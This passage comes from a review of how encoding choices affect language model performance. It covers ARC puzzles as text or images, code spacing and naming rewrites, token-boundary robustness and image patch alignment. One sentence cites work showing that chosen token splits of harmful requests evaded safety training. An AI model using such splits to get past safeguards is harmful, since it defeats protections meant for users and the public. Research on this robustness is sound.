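| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |

The gains were similar in all three, at 11 to 12.5 points. The score on ACRE rose much more, from 34.5 to 82.5 percent, when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and the weaker LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning. GPT-4o scored 93 percent on the ordinary test, so better descriptions closed about 85 percent of the gap between the two models.

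Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and sorted the failures by hand according to the first step that went wrong.

| Test | Puzzles in sample | Perception errors, before and after descriptions | Reasoning errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 50 | 39, then 24 | 5, then 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 100 | 32, then 13 | 6, then 14 |
| ACRE | 50 | 32, then 25 | 6, then 7 |

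Without descriptions, 103 of the 120 failures began with a perception error. That share overstates how much better perception would help, as the last column shows. On Mini-ARC, descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but reasoning errors rose by 8, so the model solved only 7 more puzzles. A model that misreads a puzzle may also be unable to solve it when it reads it correctly, and sorting failures by their earliest error records only the misreading.

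### Better perception or more computation?

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from descriptions entirely to perception, arguing that the reasoning did not get easier. But the two-stage method also gives the model more computation and more intermediate text, either of which can help on its own. A fairer control would have the model write something else of the same length before answering.

*Compose and Fuse*, a study of models that combine several kinds of input, offers another explanation. It reports that models have trouble recognising facts and reasoning about them in a single pass, and that prompting them to recognise the facts first and then reason restores performance. On this account, the main barrier is integration, and a model may perceive an image well enough but fail to use what it perceived.

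Neither objection easily explains why the ACRE score rose by 48 points when the describer changed, since both versions had two stages and used the same model for reasoning. This is the study's strongest evidence for a perception problem, but ACRE images contain only a handful of objects, so a good description leaves only a short logic problem. A 30 by 30 grid is much harder to put into words.

LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o were also old by the time of the study and are several generations behind current systems, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model misreads a puzzle.

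### Images for finding the rule, text for applying it

Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, divided the work at a different point, having a model first write down the rule and then apply it. At each step, they varied whether the model saw the grids as images or as nested lists. They gave each model one attempt at each of the 400 puzzles in the official ARC evaluation set.

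When they compared ways of finding the rule, the model always applied it to text:

| Model | No separate rule step, % | Rule found from text, % | Rule found from images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0 | 35.25 | 38.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.25 | 42.5 | 45.5 |

The middle column is close to the control that the description experiment lacked. Writing out a rule from text added a step and more computation, but it raised the two stronger models' scores by only a quarter of a point. Finding the rule from images instead raised all three models' scores by another 3 to 3.5 points.

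Applying the rule gave the opposite result. With the same rules, found from images, the models did far worse when they also had to read the grids as images at this step:

| Model | Rule applied to text, % | Rule applied to images, % | Puzzles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.5 | 6.25 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.75 | 23.75 | 60 |
| o4-mini | 45.5 | 25.0 | 82 |

The losses are much better established than the gains. Each of the three models got 12 to 14 more puzzles right when it used images to find the rule. If chance alone flipped 20 percent of the answers, two runs would typically differ by about nine puzzles, which is not far below those gains. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because all three models improved.

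In one puzzle, GPT-4o inferred from the lists that the rule was to select the most frequent number, which can be found without knowing which cells touch. From images, it found the correct rule, which was to keep large connected blocks of colour. However, the output must have the exact value of every cell, because a single error fails the puzzle, and Zhang and colleagues saw models confuse nearby cells in large images.

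Images also helped models check their answers. Three rounds of self-correction in text raised o4-mini from 42.25 to 43.25 percent. When a program drew each proposed answer and the model compared the drawing with the examples, the score reached 44.75 percent. Using images both to find the rule and to check the answer raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 35.0 to 42.25 percent, a gain of 29 puzzles with no change to the model.

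### Off by one row or one column

*How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) tested perception separately, because solving a puzzle also requires reasoning. The researchers asked a model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe one grid from each of five puzzles and compared its description with the real coordinates. A perfect description scored 100. The model lost points for missing, misplaced or invented features, with larger deductions for features that mattered more to the puzzle, and a very poor description could score below zero.

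Four of the nine encodings were text: the digits of each row without spaces, the digits of each column without spaces, the digits of each row with spaces, and a JSON list of lists. The other five were images at different resolutions, with a coordinate such as "P11" printed in each coloured cell.

JSON averaged 86 points over the five puzzles, columns 78, spaced digits 73 and rows 71. The images averaged between 43 and 60, even with the printed coordinates. Images did better on some grids, such as a large mosaic with a hole in it, where one image setting scored 50 and JSON scored 30.

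When the model read the grid as text, its errors depended on whether the grid was written out by row or by column. With rows, it put a green dot in column Q instead of column P. With columns, it got the columns right but placed two other dots one row too high. The small models in Ma and colleagues' table experiments made the same kind of error.

The ranking is less certain. Wen and colleagues ran one additional image setting twice, and it scored −33 on the mosaic the first time and 45 the second. The mosaic also has a large effect on the averages. Without it, JSON still has the highest average, at 100, but spaced digits move ahead of columns, 95 to 93.

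They then had the model solve one of the puzzles and measured the share of output cells it got right. The median was 0.54 with JSON alone, 0.42 with an image alone, and 0.69 with rows, columns, JSON and an image. Wen and colleagues argue that the model checks one version against another. But the combination of rows, columns and JSON without an image was also among the best, so some of the benefit may come from seeing the grid several times. This measure is also much more lenient than ARC's scoring, which gives no credit for a grid with 69 percent of its cells correct.

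### Merged dots and merged digits

Larger grids are harder for models to read, even when the question is trivial. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) placed a single X in square grids of dots, up to 300 by 300, with a space between neighbouring cells, and asked models which quarter contained it. Between the five smallest sizes and the five largest, accuracy fell from 80 to 22 percent for GPT-4o, from 86 to 35 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 98 to 61 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Guessing would score 25 percent. Giving Claude 16,000 tokens for reasoning did not help on the largest grids, where it scored 58 percent.

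The models usually named the correct quarter for the X's perceived position. Most errors were perception errors, in which the models got that position wrong.

Bai and colleagues then changed how the grid was split into tokens. In the spaced version, OpenAI's tokenizer turned each dot and its space into one token, so a row of 300 cells took about 300 tokens. Without spaces, it merged the dots irregularly into tokens of up to 32 dots, and it often split a run shorter than 32 into two tokens.

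Accuracy improved clearly when the spaces were removed, although irregular tokens might be expected to make counting harder. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model had fewer tokens to count and that the X stood out more among long runs of dots. The question also required only a rough position, so an error of one column would rarely change the quarter, though it would make an ARC answer wrong. Bai and colleagues' account of the tokens applies only to the OpenAI models, because Anthropic's tokenizer is private.

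Digits can merge too, and solving an ARC puzzle requires reading every one of them. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, the row 0003000 becomes 000, 300 and 0. If the coloured cell moves one place to the right, the row becomes 000, 030 and 0. Moving a cell or a shape across the grid can therefore change its tokens, so the model has to have learned which digits "300" and "030" contain and in what order.

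Franzen and colleagues avoided this with the reduced vocabulary described earlier, which gives every cell its own token. They also kept the grid short by leaving out delimiters that carried no information. Their solver reached 71.6 percent on the public evaluation set at about 2 cents per puzzle, and they list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8 percent for about $17. Their score does not isolate the benefit of the smaller vocabulary, because they also trained their model on ARC puzzles and used several other techniques.

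One of those techniques uses the fact that models respond differently to equivalent encodings. The solver gives the model up to 16 versions of a puzzle, made by rotating or mirroring the grids, changing the colours or reordering the examples. Rotating a grid by 90 degrees turns its columns into rows, so cells that were far apart in the text become neighbours. The solver collects every answer that the model finds likely enough in at least one version. It then has the model estimate each answer's probability in all the versions, and multiplies the estimates for each answer.

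Multiplication favours answers that hold up however the puzzle is written. An answer with a probability of 0.5 in each of two versions gets 0.25, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.09. Franzen and colleagues use a known theorem to show why this helps. Let P be the true distribution over answers, P₁ to Pₘ the model's estimates from m versions, and Q their geometric mean, scaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. If KL measures how far an estimate is from P, then

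KL(P, Q) = average of KL(P, Pⱼ) + log Z

where Z is the sum of the geometric means before scaling. Z is never more than 1, so log Z is never positive, and it equals zero only when all the versions give the same estimates. The combined estimate is therefore at least as close to the truth as the versions are on average. The more they disagree, the more it gains.

Larger grids are harder for models even when the rule stays the same. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas took 39 puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved at the first attempt and duplicated every row and column. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. It would probably have failed some of the 39 on a second run anyway, and an enlarged output has four times as many cells to write correctly. Those two effects are unlikely to account for all 31 failures, but the test doesn't show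 whether the model misread the input or miswrote the output.

### Treating the puzzles as images throughout

If text obscures the layout, one option is to avoid using a language model. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. A program draws the grid at varying sizes and positions on a larger canvas, and a standard vision model trains from scratch on these drawings, using only ARC data.

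The design has built-in assumptions that nearby cells are likely to belong together and that a shape stays the same whatever its position or size. A language model has to learn these assumptions from text. Varying the position and size also gives each patch many more possible colour combinations, which discourages memorisation.

The vision model has 18 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. It solves 54.5 percent of the original ARC puzzles, or 60.4 percent when several models vote, according to arxiviq's summary in *arc is a vision problem*. That is about as good as the average person, and strong evidence that a suitable encoding can make up for a much smaller model size. But Franzen and colleagues' solver did better from text, with one token per cell and heavy training on the format, so a language model can evidently learn to read grids as a sequence. The losses in the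 earlier experiments were in general-purpose models without such training.

### Games on a 64 by 64 grid

Misreading a grid matters more when a model has to act on it. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 edition of the benchmark, consists of small games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, chooses an action and sees the result. It has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The score for a level depends on the square of the ratio of a human player's action count to the agent's, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit.

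In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in four forms. A person needs about 10 actions to complete the level.

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| Grid of raw numbers | 200 to 300, level not completed |
| Image | 12 to 24 |
| Image and a description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python code | 6 |

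The first two rows come closest to changing only the encoding, and the difference between them is very large. But this was a single trial on one level, and a range such as "200 to 300" leaves the actual count unclear. The trial shows that raw numbers can cause a capable model to fail, but not how often. The last two rows also add content or a tool, so they measure more than the effect of encoding.

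In a second experiment, Banwait compared nine presentations of the opening screens of two games. A 28-point answer key covered what a player needs to recognise, including the player's own piece, the goal, the hazards and a plan for winning. These are five of the nine:

| Presentation | Points out of 28 | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell as text, with lists of colours and objects | 3 | 3,500 |
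| Schematic map | 8 | 100 |
| Spatial relations computed by a program | 15 | 240 |
| Guesses about what each object does | 20 | 380 |
| Map, computed relations and guesses together | 25 | 370 |

Much of the rise from 3 to 25 comes from added information. The best version labels which object is probably the player and which is probably the goal, and the answer key gives points for identifying them. It also includes relations computed by a program, such as how many steps away an object is, or that one shape is a rotated copy of another. The schematic map alone scored 8, so the new layout accounts for a much smaller gain. Banwait wrote the answer key in advance but knew which presentation each answer came from when grading. The token counts exclude any tokens the model uses to read the map as an image.

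The guesses also worked much better on the two games used to develop them. On 23 other games, the program identified the player's piece in 6 of 14 cases and the gauge for remaining moves in 10 of 20. The exact relations also worked on the other games because they are calculated from the grid. Banwait's finished system therefore marks measured facts and guesses separately, and pairs each guess with a test that takes one action, such as pressing an arrow key to see what moves.

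In complete runs over the 25 public games, the average score was 63.5 percent with this briefing on and 59.4 percent with it off. This difference is far smaller than the eightfold difference in the laboratory test. Even with the briefing off, the agent could write code to examine the grid, which probably made up for much of the missing help.

Banwait blames most of the remaining failures on "perceptual misinduction", meaning wrong beliefs about what an object is or what it does. Mistakes about function are often reasoning errors. An agent may see a yellow bar clearly and still not realise that it counts down the remaining moves, because nothing on the opening screen indicates this.

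### What text still costs a strong model

Strong systems now solve many of these puzzles, often from text. o3 had already outscored the average person on the original ARC, and by late 2026 several systems had reportedly achieved near-perfect scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Some of these systems receive the grid as raw numbers and have the model write Python to interpret it. A program can find every 3 in a list of lists without miscounting the columns, so the model no longer has to recover the layout by attention alone.

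This shows that models can read grids as text, but not how much better the same models would do with another encoding. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) gets strong results on the harder second edition by having GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 solve puzzles separately using text, images and code, then choosing among their answers. The experiments were too expensive to repeat with text, images or code left out, so the contribution of the images is unknown.

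Length is one of the remaining difficulties for a strong model. A 30 by 30 grid takes 1,861 characters as a nested list, and a puzzle with three example pairs and a test input can contain seven such grids. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a large grid may need thousands of tokens as text but only a few hundred as an image. Using code can avoid some of the reading, but it adds steps and requires a tool that not every application provides.

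Accuracy is harder to assess when a model already solves most of the puzzles, because it has little room to improve and any loss may show up only on the largest grids. A useful test would take puzzles that the model solves reliably, enlarge them in stages, and present each size as text and as an image, with and without code. Repeating the puzzles at their original size would show how many answers change by chance. Asking the model to copy each input grid before solving it would separate the puzzles it misreads from those it reads correctly but still gets wrong.

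## Code: spaces and naming styles that change the output

Program code is useful for testing encodings because the rules of the language determine which changes preserve a program's meaning. A Java compiler ignores most spaces, and renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does. Researchers can also run the code a model writes to see whether it works. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li and colleagues used these properties to measure how much meaning-preserving changes to a program affect what models do with it.

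### Twenty-four harmless rewrites

Eighteen of Li and colleagues' rules add a space between neighbouring symbols, and six change the style of names. These are four of them:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Space after a full stop | `.factorial` | `. factorial` |
| Space inside empty parentheses | `()` | `( )` |
| Space before a semicolon | `++;` | `++ ;` |
| Underscores instead of capitals in names | `sortedLst` | `sorted_lst` |

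The researchers applied one rule at a time, everywhere it fit, to 1,546 Java and Python programs from eight benchmarks covering three tasks. In repair, the model fixes a bug. In explanation, it describes a program in words and then recreates the program from that description. In translation, it turns Python into Java or the reverse. An answer counts as correct only if the program passes all its tests. The nine models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families and had between 1.3 and 70 billion parameters.

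The `.factorial` split described earlier comes from one of the translation tasks. When the tokens were ".factor" and "ial", the model named the factorial function "comb" in its translation but later referred to it as "combin", so the program failed. Adding a space after the full stop kept "factorial" whole, and the model translated the code correctly.

### Why average accuracy barely moves

Each rule changed average accuracy across the nine models by between −2.9 and +0.3 points. The largest drop for a single model was 8.3 points, when Llama 3 8B was given Java code with a space after every operator, counting brackets and punctuation as operators.

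Flip rates were higher, averaging 9.3 percent for the naming rules and 8.3 percent for the spacing rules. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate model, flipped on 6.09 percent of changed inputs overall, and on up to 60 percent under one rule. A rate that extreme can come from a handful of flips when a rule fits only a few programs in a benchmark.

These flips barely change average accuracy because most gains and losses cancel out. The six naming rules changed 2,238 inputs for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and 185 results flipped. Judging from the accuracy figures, about 102 flips were gains and 83 were losses. The net gain of 19 raised accuracy by 0.4 points across all the programs, including those the rules didn't change.

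Always choosing the most probable token rules out flips from random sampling. But any small edit might change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks early in an answer, and the rest of the answer could then differ. Li and colleagues did not test a neutral edit, such as changing a word in a comment, so it is unclear how much of the 6 percent is specific to spacing and naming.

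Changes in spacing affected larger models less. The flip rate fell from 10.2 percent in the smallest Llama model to 8.5 percent in the largest, and from 7.1 to 5.7 percent in the Qwen family. For naming styles, model size made no significant difference.

### Token boundaries or unfamiliar style?

Li and colleagues attribute the flips to the mismatch between the tokenizer's splits and the programming language's grammar. But most of the rewrites also make the code look unusual, which could cause a model to make mistakes even if every token boundary matched the grammar.

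Li and colleagues' GitHub counts, mentioned earlier, cover only some of the spacing rules, but they allow a rough check. If rarity were the main cause, the rarest spacings should do the most damage. The table lists the eight Java rules with counts, from rarest to most common:

| Spacing after the rewrite | Frequency relative to the usual spacing | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
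| `) .` | 0.06% | −0.16 |
| `( )` | 0.14% | −1.09 |
| `) ;` | 0.57% | −0.07 |
| `++ )` | 2.90% | +0.16 |
| `) )` | 3.33% | −0.30 |
| `( name` | 3.84% | −0.36 |
| `. name` | 16.22% | −1.15 |
| `. *` | 21.35% | −0.37 |

The size of these losses is not clearly related to how common the spacing is. The largest loss comes from one of the most common spacings, and the rarest spacing makes little difference. This check is weak, though, because average accuracy hides individual answers that flip between right and wrong, and the count for `. name` may include full stops in comments.

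A second comparison supports the token-boundary explanation. Llama 3's tokenizer splits `sortedLst` into "sorted", "L" and "st", but `sorted_lst` into "sorted" and "_lst". Li and colleagues compared programs in which at least one name split differently after the rewrite with programs in which none did. Under the naming rules, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B flipped on 10.6 percent of the first group and 6.6 percent of the second. Programs in the first group may contain more names, and so more edits, which could also explain the difference. Even if the splits caused the whole difference, eliminating it would lower the model's flip rate only from 8.3 to 6.6 percent for naming, and from 5.7 to 5.1 percent for spacing.

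In *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025), Pan, Sun and colleagues tested a much more drastic change of style. They removed every optional space, indent and line break from code in four languages, then had ten models fill in a missing section of each program. Input length fell by about a quarter, but average accuracy hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 scored 79.1 percent with normal formatting and 80.0 percent without it.

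Partly formatted code caused more trouble for one model, Gemini 1.5. Its accuracy fell significantly when Pan and colleagues removed only the indents, only the line breaks or only the spaces, while Claude 3.7 and GPT-4 changed by less than 1.6 percent. Each prompt also described the problem in words, so the models did not depend on the code alone. The study measured average accuracy, which could again hide many flips.

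### Same characters, different tokens

A cleaner test keeps the text identical and changes only how it is split into tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens* on 20 benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning. They split each prompt either randomly into smaller tokens or into single characters.

| Model | Score kept with random splits | Score kept with single characters |
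|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The best model kept most of its score even though these splits alter words throughout the prompt, a much bigger change than one extra space. Token boundaries therefore matter, but a capable model can still read text split in very strange ways.

Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B a piece of code and asked which of four descriptions matched it. Accuracy rose from 68.6 to 82.9 percent when they split the input into single characters instead of the standard tokens the model had trained on. The standard tokens were evidently not the best ones for this task.

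Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, ran a similar test on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks. Qwen3-8B solved almost as many problems with altered splits as with normal ones, while Gemma and Pythia models lost considerably more. For OLMo 2 7B, altered splits did more damage than typing errors, even though typing errors change the text itself. The comparison is not quite even, because the typing errors were only in the written description of each task. Some problems were solvable only with an altered split. On one of these, 13 of 256 alternative splits led to a correct program.

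Token boundaries can change a result by themselves, as Li and colleagues suspected, but these tests don't fully separate boundaries from unfamiliarity either. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, and asked it to pick the misspelled one. It did about as well as guessing, so the model apparently treats an unusual split like a misspelling.

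The robustness is also partly specific to English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi tested models in 27 languages on text split randomly into tokens. Relative to their normal level, scores fell by an average of 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 percent for Qwen3-8B and 10 percent for Gemma 3 12B. They also cite work by Geh and colleagues in which deliberately chosen splits of harmful requests got past models' safety training, with the text unchanged.

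### Where the differences arise inside the model

Li and colleagues argue that the problem starts in the early embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. They compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's internal vectors for the last token of each altered stretch before and after the rewrite. In the `.factorial` example, they compared "ial" with " factorial". They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

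Similarity was almost 0 at the first layer, rose through the middle layers and dropped again at the last. For the two rules that produce `( )` and `) .`, it stayed low in the middle layers too. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model assigns the two versions different meanings, and they report that both rules had high flip rates.

The low similarity at the first layer is weak evidence that the errors begin there. Different tokens have different input vectors, so similarity would start low even if the rewrite did no harm. To show that the errors begin at that layer, the researchers would have to correct the early vectors and see whether the wrong answers disappeared.

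Jain and colleagues found a related pattern in OLMo 2 7B. As training progressed, the differences between normal and altered splits shrank in every measured layer except the last, where they grew. Typing errors produced the same pattern, so it is not specific to tokenization problems.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that early layers help repair unusual splits. The researchers gave models text as single characters and found that many of the normal tokens could be read from the internal vectors. Removing the recovered words from the vectors, starting in early layers, sharply reduced accuracy. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in those layers reduced both recovery and accuracy.

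The amount of recovery does not explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On one set of science questions, Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70 percent of the normal tokens and lost 36 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5 7B recovered 54 percent and lost 2 points. Yang and colleagues could not trace such differences between model families to any single design feature.

### How a model tracks the length of a line

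Spacing and line breaks can also carry information that a model has to work out from its tokens. Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model predicting the next token must judge when a line is full, even though its tokens aren't labeled with their length in characters.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They took ordinary prose and wrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability. It did so in three steps:

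1. Attention in the first layers adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. Other attention units, known as heads, compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how many characters are left.
3. Later layers compare that estimate with the length of the likely next word. If the word won't fit, the model predicts a line break.

The count is approximate. After the model's first two layers, a simple readout of the count was typically off by about five characters. The count still affects the output, because the model's prediction of a line break changed when the researchers replaced the internal count with the one for another position in the line.

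Gurnee and colleagues then looked for characters that would disrupt the model's count of line length. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, lists changes in a format called a diff, which puts `@@` at the start of each changed block. Some attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to `@@`, which makes sense in a diff because the text being counted may start there. When the researchers inserted `@@` into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, these heads still attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

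Most of the 180 character pairs tested in that passage had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. The few that seriously disrupted this prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

Inserting characters changes the text, so this is not a pure test of encoding, and all 180 pairs were inserted into the same passage. But rarity cannot explain the result. `@@` misleads the model because it is familiar from diffs, where it has a particular function. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extends the work to other models and finds that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

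### Newer tests on code

The models Li and colleagues tested are now old, and later studies have used other kinds of rewrite. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two models on code that describes computer chips. Adding redundant parentheses made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fail on 21.8 percent of the items it had previously got right, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on 27.0 percent. These rates count only changes from right to wrong, so they can't be compared directly with flip rates.

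Replacing names with neutral ones raised DeepSeek's average accuracy by 9.8 points, but the model failed 19.5 percent of the items it had previously got right. The paper does not identify the cause, but lists tokenization, learned code style and prompt wording among the possibilities.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also found that models' conclusions about a program can change with its names. Unlike turning `sortedLst` into `sorted_lst`, this kind of renaming replaces the words themselves. A reader can use a name such as "total" to work out what a variable is for, and a neutral or misleading replacement removes that help even though the program runs the same way.

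Coding agents, which search through whole projects and make changes over many steps, are also sensitive to rewrites that don't change what the code does. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that the ranking of models by robustness can change when the models run in different agent software. A flip rate measured on single answers may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will behave.

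These results don't show whether the strongest current models would still change their output on 6 percent of Li and colleagues' rewrites. Testing the spacing rules on those models would be simple, since it requires only text input. Changing how the text is split into tokens without changing the text itself is harder with commercial models, because their providers usually accept text and run the tokenizer themselves.

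### Tokenizers that follow the grammar

Li and colleagues call for tokenizers that respect the grammar of programming languages, but they did not build or test one. Several groups had already tried a similar approach in 2020 and 2021, according to *A Survey on Pretrained Language Models for Neural Code Intelligence* (2022). They split code by the programming language's own rules before applying a subword tokenizer. Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 tokenizer by Chirkova and Troshin that fits code syntax better, uses fewer tokens and preserves performance.

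Such a tokenizer could make `.factorial` and `. factorial` produce the same units, but it would not remove the effect of naming styles, which caused slightly more flips than spacing did. A compiler treats `sortedLst` and `sorted_lst` as different names, and the grammar doesn't specify how to split them. Prompts also mix code with prose and error messages, which don't follow a programming grammar.

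The choice of tokenizer can make a model more robust, at least on general text. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, then tested them on questions with typos, unusual characters and similar changes. Two unconventional tokenizers were clearly more robust than the standard ones. One splits text into single bytes and the other looks ahead before each cut, so grammar doesn't explain the robustness of either. All 14 models struggled with LaTeX and other technical notation.

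Changing the tokenizer usually means retraining the model, at least in part. Training an existing model on text split into tokens in many different ways takes less compute. Ghosh and Jyothi found that a small amount of this training made models more robust to unusual splits, and that training on English alone also helped in other languages. They did not test the method on code.

A developer can avoid rare spacings by running a standard formatter on code before a model reads it. That would have prevented Llama 3 8B's 8-point loss, but the standard format may not be the best one for a particular program. When tests are available, the developer can have the model try several times and keep a program that passes. Jain and colleagues found that producing these attempts by ordinary random sampling solved more problems than using altered splits, for the same number of prompt tokens.

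## Images: text and diagrams read as pixels

An image can lose detail before it reaches the model, whereas a word that a tokenizer splits awkwardly still arrives with all its letters. A screenshot, scanned page or picture of a grid goes through several stages of processing, and each stage can change the model's answer even when a person would see no difference in the content.

### From pixels to vectors

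*Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) describes how an image reaches the language model. Software first resizes the image to suit the model. The vision encoder, the part of the model that handles images, then cuts the image into patches, typically 14×14 or 16×16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Another component converts these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside text.

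*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that larger patches save computation but lose detail. A square image 1,024 pixels wide divides into 4,096 patches that are 16 pixels wide, but only 1,024 patches that are 32 pixels wide. Many models also limit the number of vectors per image, and software shrinks any image that would exceed the limit.

Schild and de Melo tested ten models on 1,000 questions about images. They enlarged each image or placed it on a bigger white canvas, which left the relevant content unchanged. Llama 3.2 11B got about half the questions wrong at the original size. It got only 11.4 percent of all questions wrong in every version, and the other 38.7 percent it had missed at the original size were answered correctly in at least one altered version. Each added version gives a model another chance to guess, so not all of those correct answers show real ability.

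The effect of changing an image's size or shape varied by model. Pixtral-12B kept an average of 89 percent of its correct answers when the images grew, but only 52 percent when white space stretched them in one direction. Qwen3-VL-8B kept 68 percent when the images grew and 84 percent when they were stretched. For most models, white space in one direction did more harm than white space in both, although it created fewer patches. Schild and de Melo conclude that the harm comes more from unusual image shapes, which disrupt how a model tracks position, than from the extra blank patches.

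### Grid cells and patch edges

Suppose a program draws a grid with cells 16 pixels wide, and the vision encoder cuts the picture into patches 14 pixels wide, both starting at the left edge of the image. Cell edges fall at 16, 32 and 48 pixels, patch edges at 14, 28 and 42, and so on. The edges next line up at 112 pixels, the smallest multiple of both 16 and 14, after 7 cells or 8 patches.

| Cell | Pixels covered | Patch edge inside the cell | Width on each side |
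|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 16 | 14 | 14 and 2 |
| 2 | 16 to 32 | 28 | 12 and 4 |
| 3 | 32 to 48 | 42 | 10 and 6 |
| 4 | 48 to 64 | 56 | 8 and 8 |
| 5 | 64 to 80 | 70 | 6 and 10 |
| 6 | 80 to 96 | 84 | 4 and 12 |
| 7 | 96 to 112 | 98 | 2 and 14 |

The same happens vertically, so every cell is spread over four patches. A block of 7 by 7 cells covers 64 patches. The four corner patches each show a single cell, 24 show parts of two cells, and 36 show parts of four. Shrinking the picture to seven-eighths of its size would make each cell 14 pixels wide and line up the cell edges with the patch edges. If a 7-pixel margin were then added at the top and left, the patch edges would run through the middle of every cell.

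A patch that mixes several cells can still preserve information about them, because its vector can record more than one colour. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much survives by training a small program, called a probe, to recover the colours of grids from the vision encoder's vectors. The images were 512 pixels wide, and the patches were 16 pixels wide.

Accuracy generally fell as the grids became denser, but it had local peaks at 32 by 32 cells, where each patch holds one cell, and at 48 by 48, where three cells fit across two patches. Grids of 64 by 64 cells did worse than slightly smaller or larger ones, even though exactly four cells fit in each patch. Zhang and colleagues say this is because every cell in the 64 by 64 grid touches a patch edge, while a misaligned grid has some cells wholly inside a patch, and those cells are easier to recover.

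Aligning an image's content with the model's patches can also reduce accuracy. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) reports that models' accuracy at counting grid cells falls sharply when cell edges line up with patch edges, because the patches then contain no visible boundaries.

Patch edges can cut through letters too. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) shifted page images in two-pixel steps and had a model transcribe them. Within one range of text density, nearly every page with many errors had almost none at its best position. The model was clearly able to read these pages, since a shift of a few pixels let it transcribe them almost perfectly. An arbitrary shift might not help, though, because this result uses the best of many positions.

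Much of the loss in the grid experiments came after the vision encoder. GPT-5-mini copied 97.3 percent of 6 by 6 grids perfectly but not one 9 by 9 grid, although each cell in the larger grid was about 57 pixels wide. Qwen3-VL-8B named 35 percent of the cells correctly in 12 by 12 grids with three colours, which is close to guessing. The probe recovered every cell of 32 by 32 grids from the vectors produced by the same model's vision encoder. The comparison is uneven because the probe had been trained on such grids and the full model had not, but the vectors evidently contained the colours.

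### Reading the question but skipping the working

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a similar gap with written questions by testing six open models and GPT-5.2 on seven benchmarks. Five consist of text, which the researchers rendered as black-on-white images: MMLU and GPQA (academic knowledge), AI2-ARC (school science, unrelated to the ARC puzzles), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The other two, QASPER (questions about scientific papers) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles), came with real pages.

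The researchers compared five input modes:

- everything as text
- everything as an image
- the instruction as text and the rest as an image
- an image, with a request to transcribe it and then answer in the same response
- an image to transcribe, followed by a separate request to answer from the transcript

GSM8K produced the largest gaps. The table leaves out the fourth mode, in which several models scored zero.

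| Model | Text, % | Image, % | Text instruction and image, % | Own transcript, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 68.2 |
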